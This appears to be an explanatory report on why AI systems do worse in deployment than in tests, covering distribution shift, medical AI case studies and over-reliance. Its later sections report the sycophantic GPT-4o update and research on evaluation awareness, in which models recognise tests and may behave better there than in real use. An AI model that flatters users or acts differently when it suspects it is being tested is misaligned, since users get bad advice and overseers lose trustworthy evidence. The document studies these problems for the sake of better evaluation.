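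P(y | x) changes in that example too, but only as the new share of cases dictates. In *concept shift*, also called concept drift, the relation between input and label itself changes:

Q(y | x) ≠ P(y | x), even if Q(x) = P(x).

If a government lowers the speed limit on unsigned town streets from 30 to 20, a model that infers the limit from a photograph of the street will then be wrong about every such street. The photographs look the same as before, so unlabelled footage would not reveal the problem. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who compiled the *WILDS* datasets for studying distribution shift, note that many shifts in medicine are of this type, because hospitals change their procedures or the definition of a diagnosis. They also give an example from genetics, where regulatory proteins attach to DNA in different combinations in different cell types. The same DNA sequence can therefore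 be a binding site in one cell type but not in another, and a model given only the sequence cannot be right about both.

Some inputs are of a kind that the model never trained on (Q(x) > 0 where P(x) = 0). In the extreme case, an object's class is missing from the model's list of answers. A classifier that must choose from the list will always get such an object wrong, so if 3% of the inputs in use belong to new classes, its error is at least 3%, however well it learned the old ones. Mohseni and colleagues recommend that a system detect such inputs and decline to answer.

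An input can be unfamiliar even when every part of it is familiar. The National Academies committee describes a racing drone, from a 2023 study, that learned to fly by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a slight change to the track, human champions easily outperformed the learned controllers. The committee also describes the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. She was walking a bicycle across the road at night, and the car's software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, which delayed the braking. People, bicycles and dark roads are all common, but the combination is much rarer.

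Rare cases can cause dangerous failures even when the inputs don't shift. If a kind of scene has frequency f, the probability that a random test set of n scenes contains no examples of it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a scene that occurs once in 10,000, a test set of 2,000 has an 82% chance of missing it. A fleet that processes ten million scenes will encounter about a thousand examples. If the classifier fails on all of them, its error rises by only 0.01 percentage points, so the error rate in use will look fine even if every one of these failures is dangerous.

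There may also be many kinds of rare scene. If there are 500, and each occurs once in 10,000 scenes, together they make up 5% of all driving. The test set will contain about 100 rare scenes, which gives a fair but rough estimate of the error on rare scenes as a group. But about 400 of the 500 kinds will be missing, so the test can't show which of those the classifier gets wrong.

### Splitting the fog gap

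In the case of the road-scene classifier, suppose that the cars met more fog than the test had contained, and thicker fog.

| | Share of test | Error in test | Share of use | Error in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 95% | 4% | 75% | 4% |
| Fog | 5% | 24% | 25% | 40% |
| All scenes | 100% | 5% | 100% | 13% |

The test error is 0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 24%, or 5%. If the share of foggy scenes rises to 25% and the classifier's error in each kind of weather stays the same, the total error becomes 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 24%, or 9%. If denser fog then raises the error on foggy scenes from 24% to 40%, the total becomes 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 40%, or 13%. Four points of the eight-point increase come from the new mix of weather, and four from higher error within fog.

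The same calculation works for any set of groups. Write p and q for a group's share of the test and of use, and e and e′ for the model's error on the group in the test and in use. Then

deployment gap = Σ (q − p) × e + Σ q × (e′ − e), summed over the groups.

The first sum is the effect of the mix, and the second is the effect of changes within groups. Both are covariate shift, since fog does not change whether a pedestrian is there. But they put the developers in very different positions.

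The developers could have predicted the first four points before release. The test already included foggy scenes and showed that the classifier did badly on them, so they only needed to know how often the cars would meet fog, which they could have found in weather records without labelling new data. If the fog is as thin as in the test, the error is 4% plus 20 points times the share of foggy scenes, so a developer who can accept 10% error knows that fog can make up to 30% of the scenes. Adding similar foggy scenes to the training set would probably reduce the 24% error in fog. The developers could also forbid driving in fog, or weight the test results by the expected weather.

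None of this would have revealed the other four points, because the test had no dense fog and reweighting the thin-fog results can't measure the error in dense fog. The developers need labelled images of dense fog, first to discover that the error there is 40% and then to train on. Until they have these images, they might keep the cars off the road when visibility is lower than any in the test.

The even split depends on changing the mix first. If the fog had become denser while its share stayed at 5%, the error would have risen only from 5% to 5.8%. The rise in the share of fog from 5% to 25% would then account for the other 7.2 points. More than 3 of the 8 points exist only because the fog was both denser and more common, and assigning them to either cause is a matter of convention. Starting from the 13% is more useful for choosing a repair. Reducing the error in dense fog to 24% would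 lower the overall error by 4 points, and reducing the share of fog to 5% would lower it by 7.2.

The split also has sampling error. Only 100 of the test scenes (5%) were foggy, and the classifier got 24 of them wrong, so the 95% interval for its error in thin fog is about 17% to 33%. In use, it got 500 of 1,250 foggy scenes wrong, which gives an interval of 37% to 43%. The intervals don't overlap, so the error in fog did rise, but these data are not enough to tell whether it rose by 5 points or by 25.

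### Unfamiliar inputs and harder inputs

The denser fog might have raised the error because the classifier had not trained on fog that dense, or because pedestrians in dense fog are hard for any classifier to detect. Koh and colleagues face the same question with photographs of wheat fields. Their training images came from Europe, and many of the test images came from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and crowded heads of wheat are harder to tell apart. A model could therefore do worse in a region with denser wheat even if it had trained only on images from that region.

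They answer the question by training one model on the original data and another on a mixture that includes some data from the new conditions. They then give both models the same test from the new conditions, so any difference in error is due to the training data. Suppose a version of the road-scene classifier trained on dense fog still had a 35% error rate in it. Only 5 of the 16 extra points would then come from unfamiliarity. More data would not remove the other 11, and the car might need radar or a rule that it stops in dense fog.

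Koh and colleagues used this comparison where they had enough data. Elsewhere they compared the same model's score under familiar conditions with its score under new ones, or its average score with its score on the group where it did worst.

| Task | What is new in the test | Comparison score | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue images | Hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
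| Identifying land use from satellites, worst region | Year | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Detecting wheat heads | Country | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Completing program code | Software project | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Spotting toxic comments, worst group | Emphasis on one group | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Identifying animals (F1 score) | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |

The wheat and satellite rows use the stricter comparison. In the tumour row, the share of mistakes more than quadrupled, from 6.8% to 29.7%. The two scores come from different hospitals' images, so part of the increase could be due to harder images, though earlier research suggests that hospitals in such datasets differ mainly in how they stain the tissue. The F1 score in the last row reflects both missed animals and false identifications, and this version weights rare and common species equally.

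Shifts can also compound. In the satellite data, the gap between regions appeared only when the images came from later years than the training data. A developer who compared the regions only on images from the training years would have missed it.

These drops are larger than a developer should expect from a typical shift, because Koh and colleagues left out datasets without a large drop. They report that new product categories and later dates made only a modest difference to models that judged Amazon reviews, and that a change of location did not hurt performance on some datasets, including the driving dataset BDD100K. They also found a large disparity that did not come from a shift. Models that predicted whether a pedestrian stopped by New York police had a weapon did worst on Black and Hispanic people, who made up over 90% of the stops. Training specifically on the groups with the worst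 results did not help. Koh and colleagues suspect that the records for those groups were noisier, perhaps because of biased policing.

They then tried three training methods designed to make models more robust. These clearly helped only with the toxic comments, where *Group DRO*, which trains for the worst-scoring group instead of the average, raised accuracy on the worst group from 56% to 70%. That group was a minority in the training data, so this case is like the mix of weather in the fog example. For new hospitals, cameras and countries, Group DRO had no examples of the new conditions to give more weight to, and it did no better than ordinary training, and often worse.

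### Results since 2020

Later models still have this problem. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) trained a network from scratch on the animal photographs for 300 passes through the data. Training accuracy reached 93%. The F1 score reached 29% on new photographs from familiar cameras, but on photographs from new cameras it levelled off at about 10% after 100 passes. The two F1 scores are directly comparable, but accuracy is a different measure, so the fall from 93% to 29% overstates the generalisation gap. A developer who tracked only the familiar cameras would have seen slow improvement over the last 200 passes, although performance on new cameras had stopped improving.

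Most developers would now start from a model that has already learned from a huge number of images, such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) found that CLIP did poorly on the animal and satellite datasets without fine-tuning (further training on the task), and that fine-tuning improved its results substantially. But too much fine-tuning can undo some of the benefit. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that as fine-tuning went on, existing methods fitted the training distribution better but gradually lost accuracy on shifted data. The paper proposes a method that avoids this, and reports a gain of 1.4% on the animal dataset in a score that combines results from familiar and new cameras.

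A change of continent or habitat can increase error more than a change of camera. *WildIng* (2026) tested a version of CLIP with a small trained add-on, which identified 84.8% of animals correctly on the dataset it had trained on. Its accuracy fell to 27.5% and 16.2% on two tests from a different dataset. A wildlife agency in the region covered by that second dataset would learn almost nothing from the 84.8% about how well the model would work there.

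### Moving a model between hospitals

Medicine has some of the best evidence that error rises when the inputs change, because researchers can test the same model on another hospital's records. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used about 158,000 X-rays from three American institutions. They trained a network on images from two of them, the National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC (the chance of ranking a patient with pneumonia above one without it) was 0.93 on held-out images from those two institutions and 0.82 on images from the third, in Indiana.

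The network could score well by recognising which hospital an image came from, without detecting signs of pneumonia. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health, and a network could tell which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have produced an AUC of about 0.86. This does not prove that the network relied on the hospital, but doing so would have improved its performance on the training data without helping it on the images from Indiana.

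The Epic Sepsis Model was used much more widely. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sold it to hospitals to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked its scores for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance, but in Michigan it was 0.63. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. It still raised an alert for 18% of all patients, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had sepsis.

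Different patients may not explain the whole drop in AUC. The result also depends on how researchers define sepsis and when they decide it began, and a model that gets credit for warnings issued after doctors have started treatment will look better than it is. The patients, the share of them with sepsis and the definition of the label could all have differed at once. The Michigan doctors could learn that the alerts were of little use in their hospital without separating these factors, but Epic would need to separate them to choose a remedy. It would need local data if the patients differ, and an agreement about what the model should predict if the definition is disputed.

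### Shortcuts

A *shortcut*, or spurious correlation, is a feature of the input that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on surgical ink markings. Doctors had drawn these around lesions they thought were cancerous, so ink in a photograph was strong evidence of cancer. But a model meant to help doctors diagnose cancer will be given photographs taken before anyone has marked the skin.

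A held-out test can't reveal this shortcut, because the test photographs have ink marks too. The test can even favour a model that relies on the shortcut. Suppose 90% of the cancers in the data have ink around them and no harmless lesion does. A model that detects only ink misses 10% of cancers and raises no false alarms. It scores better in the test than a model that uses the lesion's appearance and misses 15%. In a clinic with no ink, the first model misses every cancer and the second still misses 15%.

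If developers can guess what the shortcut is, they can break the correlation in the data, for example by cropping out the ink or photographing harmless lesions with ink around them. The National Academies committee notes that the stronger goal in safety-critical systems is to guarantee that everything the model has learned has a causal basis. Methods for learning causal relationships often require controlled interventions, which would be hard to carry out in such systems. Software that highlights which parts of an image influenced the answer can help people find shortcuts. The committee compares it to a debugger and says it takes too much labour to use at scale.

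### Models with equal test error that diverge in use

In the ink example, the model with the best test score is the wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues focus on a different case, in which a good model and a bad one get the same test score. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Nothing in the procedure then favours the good model, so which one it returns depends on arbitrary details.

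Their simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic with two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease and the number of days D for which that person stays infectious. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. An epidemic with β = 1.3 and D = 1 and another with β = 0.4 and D = 10 both grow at a rate of 0.3 a day and fit the early data equally well. But the first peaks with about 3% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 40%. More precise data from the same early weeks could not distinguish between them, but another kind of evidence could, such as a study of how long patients remain infectious.

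Neural networks have millions of unknowns, so this can happen in far more ways. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting values and other chance elements of training. They tested all 50 on ordinary images, artificially degraded images, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

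| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Very bright | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies' scores varied over 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images gave little or no indication of its score on pixelated ones. Even copies with similar overall scores got different images wrong. Two of them typically disagreed on 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images.

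The seed still matters less than the change in inputs. Pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, and a lucky seed would have recovered perhaps 5 of them. Underspecification mostly makes a model's behaviour less predictable. A developer who retrains a model on the same data and gets the same test score can't be sure that it will behave like the old one in bad conditions.

D'Amour and colleagues found similar behaviour in a medical system. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies varied more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two of the copies predicted probabilities that were about equally trustworthy on every familiar camera, but clearly differed in trustworthiness on the new one. Some extra variation was expected because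 the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but the researchers tested for this and found that the smaller sample was unlikely to explain the whole difference (p = 0.007).

Koh and colleagues did not see the same pattern. The standard deviation between repeated runs averaged 2.0 points before a shift and 2.6 points after it, excluding two datasets where they scored only a small subgroup. They suggest that it may have helped to train on data from many hospitals or cameras, and to choose between models using a validation set from conditions outside the training data. If they are right, developers can benefit from doing the same. A simple precaution is to train several copies with different seeds and test them all on the conditions that matter most. If their results differ, the ordinary test score should not be used to choose between them.

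### A bound on error after a shift

Theorists have tried to limit how far error can rise when P changes to Q. The best-known result is due to Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It covers two-class problems with the zero-one loss. Write R_P(h) and R_Q(h) for the expected error of a classifier h under each distribution, and H for the family of classifiers that h belongs to. Then, for every h in H,

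R_Q(h) ≤ R_P(h) + ½ d(P, Q) + λ.

The first term, R_P(h), is the expected error on data like the test data, and an ordinary test estimates it.

The second term, ½ d(P, Q), measures how different the two sets of inputs are, counting only differences that classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers in H disagree at some rate on inputs from P and at some rate on inputs from Q, and the term is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair in H. It involves no labels, so developers can in principle estimate it from unlabelled images, some from the test set and some from use. In practice they often train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its accuracy as a rough measure of the distance.

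The third term, λ, is the smallest value of R_P(h′) + R_Q(h′) over all classifiers h′ in the family. It is small if one classifier could do well in both settings, and large if the correct answers differ between them.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on an input from Q, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree, so R_Q(h) is at most R_Q(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree under Q. By the definition of the distance, their disagreement rate under Q is at most their disagreement rate under P plus ½ d(P, Q). They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate under P is at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since R_P(h*) + R_Q(h*) = λ.

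Developers can't measure λ without labels from use, because it includes an error rate under Q. In the speed-limit example, the photographs look the same before and after the change in the law, so the second term is zero. If unsigned town streets make up 30% of the photographs, every classifier must be wrong about them either before or after the change, so λ is at least 30%. The change in the law therefore shows up only in λ, the term that developers can't measure without those labels. If they had enough labelled data from use to estimate λ, they could measure R_Q(h) directly and would not need the bound.

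The second term is also a problem when the family is large. Neural networks are flexible enough to distinguish road footage from test images by tiny traces such as the camera's compression. The family therefore contains a pair of networks that agree on nearly all the test images and disagree on nearly all the road images. This makes the distance term close to 100% and the bound vacuous, even if the traces don't affect how well h spots pedestrians. The bound is also practically the same for all 50 copies of ResNet-50, because the only term that depends on h is its ordinary error, so it can't be used to identify which copies cope with pixelation.

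The bound is more useful as a list of what has to go right. A developer who argues that a model will work in a new city because its test error is low and the streets look similar has addressed two terms and assumed that the third, λ, is small. The bound also explains how some attempts to adapt a model can make it less accurate. Training can make images from two hospitals look alike inside a network, which reduces the distance. But if the network discards details that reveal tumours in the process, no classifier can do well with what is left, and λ rises. *CORAL*, one of the methods that Koh and colleagues tried, pushes a network's internal features to have similar averages and correlations at every training hospital. On the tumour images from a new hospital, its average accuracy was 59.5%, against 70.3% for ordinary training, although results varied so much between runs that the difference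 could be partly chance.

### When error is lower in use

Operational error can also be lower than test error. The simplest reason is that hard cases make up a larger share of the test than of the inputs the system will meet in use. Developers may design the test this way on purpose. If half of the road-scene classifier's test scenes had been foggy, and its error rates on foggy and clear scenes had been the same as in the original test, its test error would have been 14%. On roads with 25% fog of the same kind, its operational error would be 9%, a deployment gap of −5 points.

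Mohseni and colleagues explain that ImageNet-A consists of unaltered images chosen because leading classifiers got them wrong. Error on such a set is high by construction, so it is very weak evidence of how often a classifier fails on ordinary photographs. The set is useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, but comparisons are unfair to the models whose mistakes were used to choose the images.

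Label shift can also lower the error. The pneumonia model had an error of 8% when one in five patients was ill and 5.3% when one in fifty was, so a hospital that tested it in winter would see fewer mistakes in summer. Developers can also cause a favourable shift by restricting the conditions in which the system runs. If a car is designed not to drive in fog, its classifier processes only clear scenes, on which it is wrong 4% of the time.

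The National Academies committee wants the risk to stay below the tolerable level across a range of scenario mixes. For the road-scene classifier, this might mean every mix in which 0 to 40% of scenes are foggy. The committee warns that a single model designed for every mix may be so cautious that it performs poorly, and suggests that systems that adapt to current conditions could do better.

A small or negative deployment gap does not prove that the model copes well with the conditions in use. For example, the classifier has an error of 14% on the test with half foggy scenes, and an operational error of 13% on the real roads, where 25% of scenes have the denser fog. Its error in fog has risen from 24% to 40%, and its overall error is lower only because clear weather is more common on the roads than in the test.

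## Higher error from users, feedback and models that recognise tests

Operational error can exceed test error even when the inputs in use look just like the test inputs. A test usually scores only the model's answers, but the harm depends on what people do with them. A deployed model's answers can also change the data it receives later. Some language models can recognise a test, and they may behave better during it than afterwards.

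### Medical advice from language models

Large language models (LLMs) now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study run from the University of Oxford, tested whether they also give the public good advice. Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each case.

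The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two cases. They randomly assigned people to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers.

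When the models received the full text of a case, they chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average. People using the same models did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group. The difference between the models alone and people using them was much larger for naming at least one relevant condition.

| Who names the condition | At least one relevant condition | None |
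|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole case | 94.9% | 5.1% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | about 69% | about 31% |
| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | over 65.5% |

The error of the person and the model together (last row) is over twelve times the model's own error (first row). The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a model. If people with a model succeeded about a third of the time, the control group succeeded a little under half the time.

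The middle row helps to show where the answers went wrong. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described bleeding around the brain in very similar terms, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

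Even when a model suggested a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The conditions in participants' final answers were correct 38.7% of the time, so participants could barely tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) proposes splitting a gap like this into one term for each assumption behind the benchmark:

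performance in deployment − performance on the benchmark = Σ Γₐ, summed over the assumptions a.

In the Oxford study, one assumption is that the model receives all the relevant facts, and another is that the user passes on a correct answer. Dropping the first assumption raises the error by about 26 percentage points, and then dropping the second raises it by at least another 34. As with the fog and the road-scene classifier, the amount attributed to each assumption depends on the order in which they are dropped, and the paper treats these amounts as a rough guide to which assumptions most need testing.

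The comparison somewhat favours the models, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had more chances of a match. This might explain part of the 60-point gap, but it does not explain why people with a model did worse than people without one, since both groups were scored the same way.

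Two tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions on the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while people using it scored under 20%. They also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on the different medical cases were unrelated to those of real people.

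The participants read about invented illnesses, so they may have been less careful than real patients. The study also dates from autumn 2024, and newer models do better on medical benchmarks. A model that asked more questions would probably recover some of the 26 points lost in conversation. It is less clear whether people would then choose the right condition from its suggestions. Bean and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any release.

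### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Google studied a model in Thailand that looked for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only around 200 retina specialists. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed the model's use in eleven clinics and interviewed the nurses. They found that several social and environmental factors affected the model's performance and the nurses' work. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes the study as one of the first of its kind to be published.

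An ordinary accuracy figure can leave out much of what happens in a clinic. If a model grades 95% of clear photographs correctly, but one photograph in five is too poor to grade, only 76% of patients get a correct result that day. Another 4% get a wrong result, and the 20% who get no result may have to travel to a specialist. If researchers removed the poor photographs from the test set, they would measure an error of 5%.

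*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* later reported results for 7,651 patients screened in Thailand's national programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The model was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease. The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), for reasons that included eye disease, poor vision and ungradable photographs. The results are good evidence that a model can be accurate in working clinics.

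However, the 94.7% is the accuracy of the model alone. Retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the error that reached patients also depended on them. A clinic that adopted the model because it had no specialist would not have that check, and more of the model's mistakes would reach its patients.

### Over-reliance

A developer may argue that a model's mistakes are tolerable because a person reviews its answers. How much protection this gives depends on which answers the person changes. For a question with two possible answers, let m be the model's error rate. Let a be the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer accepts, and b the share of its right answers that the reviewer rejects. Then

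error of person and model together = m × a + (1 − m) × b.

*Over-reliance* means that a is high, and under-reliance means that b is high. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate, and the reviewer accepts 80% of its wrong answers and rejects 2% of its right ones. The combined error is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 2%, or 5.9%, which is higher than the model's error alone. A developer who had assumed that reviewers catch 90% of wrong answers and never reject a right one would have claimed a combined error of 0.5%.

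Over-reliance is hard to avoid when mistakes are rare. A reviewer who rightly agrees with the model 19 times out of 20 has little reason to check the twentieth answer carefully. If the developer lowers the model's error to 1%, reviewers may check even less, so each remaining mistake is more likely to get through. As with a backup detector, the reviewer may also struggle with the same cases as the model, and so catch a far smaller share of its actual mistakes than of mistakes planted at random.

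The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) is a review of research on general-purpose AI by over 100 experts. It finds growing evidence of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, among people using generative AI. It mentions remedies such as making people more accountable for their decisions and running "reliance drills" to monitor how much staff depend on a system. If a drill included known mistakes, the share that staff accepted would estimate a.

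People can also rely on a model too little. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI alone. In their own study, some participants trusted a model for poor reasons (one said it "seemed pretty confident"), but the biggest loss came from people not using correct suggestions.

Reliance can also change the safety objective. The limit on the sign detector's error assumes that pilots are looking for the signs themselves. If they come to expect an alert and look less carefully, a missed alert becomes more dangerous, and the limit is no longer strict enough.

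### Predictions that change the data

A model's output can also change later inputs and their labels. For example, a forecast that a road will be clear can attract enough drivers to block it. Researchers call this *performative prediction*. In the formula for expected error, P(x, y) becomes P_h(x, y), a distribution that depends on the model h. The shifts described earlier, by contrast, were the same whichever model the developer released. Data collected before release cannot come from P_h unless an earlier model had the same effect.

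Suppose a lender charges everyone the same interest, and 8% of a certain group of borrowers default. A new model learns this from past loans and predicts 8%, which is exactly right on held-out data from the same years. The lender then starts charging more to groups with a higher predicted rate. Higher interest makes loans harder to repay, so the group's default rate becomes

6% + 0.4 × predicted rate.

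When the model predicts a default rate of 8%, the actual rate is 9.2%. The lender retrains the model on the new loans, and it predicts 9.2%, which pushes the actual rate up to about 9.7%. After several rounds, both numbers settle at 10%, because 6% + 0.4 × 10% = 10%. If each extra percentage point of predicted default caused more than one extra point of actual default, both numbers would keep rising.

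At 10%, the model is accurate again and the deployment gap is zero, but more people are defaulting than before the lender used it. A low error rate shows that the predictions match the outcomes, but they can match because the predictions caused the outcomes. To discover the harm, the lender would need to compare borrowers charged according to the model with similar borrowers charged the old rate.

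Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome. If a hospital model warns of sepsis and early treatment prevents it, the record may show a false alarm. A model retrained on such records could stop giving warnings for the kinds of patients it has helped most.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' reactions to one version of a chatbot can become training data for the next. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the updated model confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

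OpenAI trains its chat models partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes responses and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. The ratings combine several *reward signals*, such as whether a response is correct or safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

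Before the release, OpenAI ran several kinds of test:

- *Offline evaluations* on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. None of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy.
- *A/B tests*, which gave the new model to a small number of users and compared the results with the old one, suggested that people liked it.
- *Expert testers* spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned with its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

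OpenAI decided to release the update because the numbers were good and the experts' doubts were subjective. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test used real people with their own questions, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the failure. The problem was how the test measured response quality. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and OpenAI had just given those ratings more influence in training. A model trained to get approval will tend to do well on a measure of approval, whether or not its advice is good.

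OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it had seen from early usage and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended, and had changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. The company began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations. It also promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to stop a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It planned an optional early trial to get direct feedback from users, and promised to give expert testers' impressions more weight. The sycophancy test should catch a repeat of this failure, while the early trial and the expert testers are more useful for finding failures that nobody has thought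 to measure yet.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues use the term *evaluation gap* for the difference between how general-purpose AI performs in pre-release tests and how it performs in the real world. They write that "pre-deployment evaluations often fail to predict real-world behaviour". The term is broader than "deployment gap" because it also covers benchmarks that don't measure the ability they are meant to, and failures that the test designers didn't anticipate.

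One study in the report resembles the GPT-4o case. Researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores remained similar to those of the original models. Another study examined more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found that models with strong benchmark scores sometimes gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

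Bengio and colleagues write that since their previous report, in January 2025, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

### Why a recognised test is weak evidence

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test. It weakens the evidence from a test only if the model behaves differently as a result. Let r be the share of test cases that the model takes for a test, and r′ the share of cases in use that it takes for one. Let e be its failure rate when it suspects a test and e′ its failure rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs, then

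deployment gap = (r − r′) × (e′ − e).

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of risky requests when it does not recognise a test, and to none when it does. Suppose also that it never mistakes ordinary use for a test, so its failure rate in use is 2%. If it recognises 30% of test cases, the measured failure rate is 1.4%, fairly close to the true rate. If it recognises 90%, the measured rate is 0.2%, a tenth of the true rate. If it recognises every case, testers find no failures, however many prompts they try.

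*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) distinguishes this from distribution shift and contamination. The task can be the same in the test and in use, and the model need never have seen it before, but the surrounding context differs. For example, a test might include an implausible company name or a tool that returns suspiciously convenient results. Apollo Research (2026), a company that tests AI models, warns that a system capable of both deception and evaluation awareness could appear harmless in tests and act differently once released. A gap can also arise without deception, since a model may have learned to answer more cautiously when a prompt resembles the safety exercises in its training.

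### How often models recognise tests

Researchers can measure recognition by counting how often a model mentions in its answer or written reasoning that it may be in a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, did this with Anthropic's Claude models in simulated research jobs that gave them opportunities to sabotage safety work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) used questions about honesty to test six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A group called Neo Research used fictional scenarios that threatened a model's goals or continued operation, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

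| Model | What the researchers counted | Share of cases | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mentions of a possible test | 26.5% without reasoning, 36.3% with it | Souly and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (pre-release) | Mentions of a possible test | 12.7% without reasoning, 17.1% with it | Souly and colleagues |
| Six open-weight models | Any sign of awareness in the output | 0.2% to 6.1% | Heidari and colleagues |
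| Kimi K2.6 | Recognised the test and adjusted its response | 60% | The Next Web |
| GLM 5.1 | Same | 39% | The Next Web |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Same | 17% | The Next Web |

These rates depend on the test as well as the model. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 10% to 15% of a different set of audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. The rates in the table therefore can't be used to rank models from different studies. Neo Research's figures also include a change in behaviour, which the others don't.

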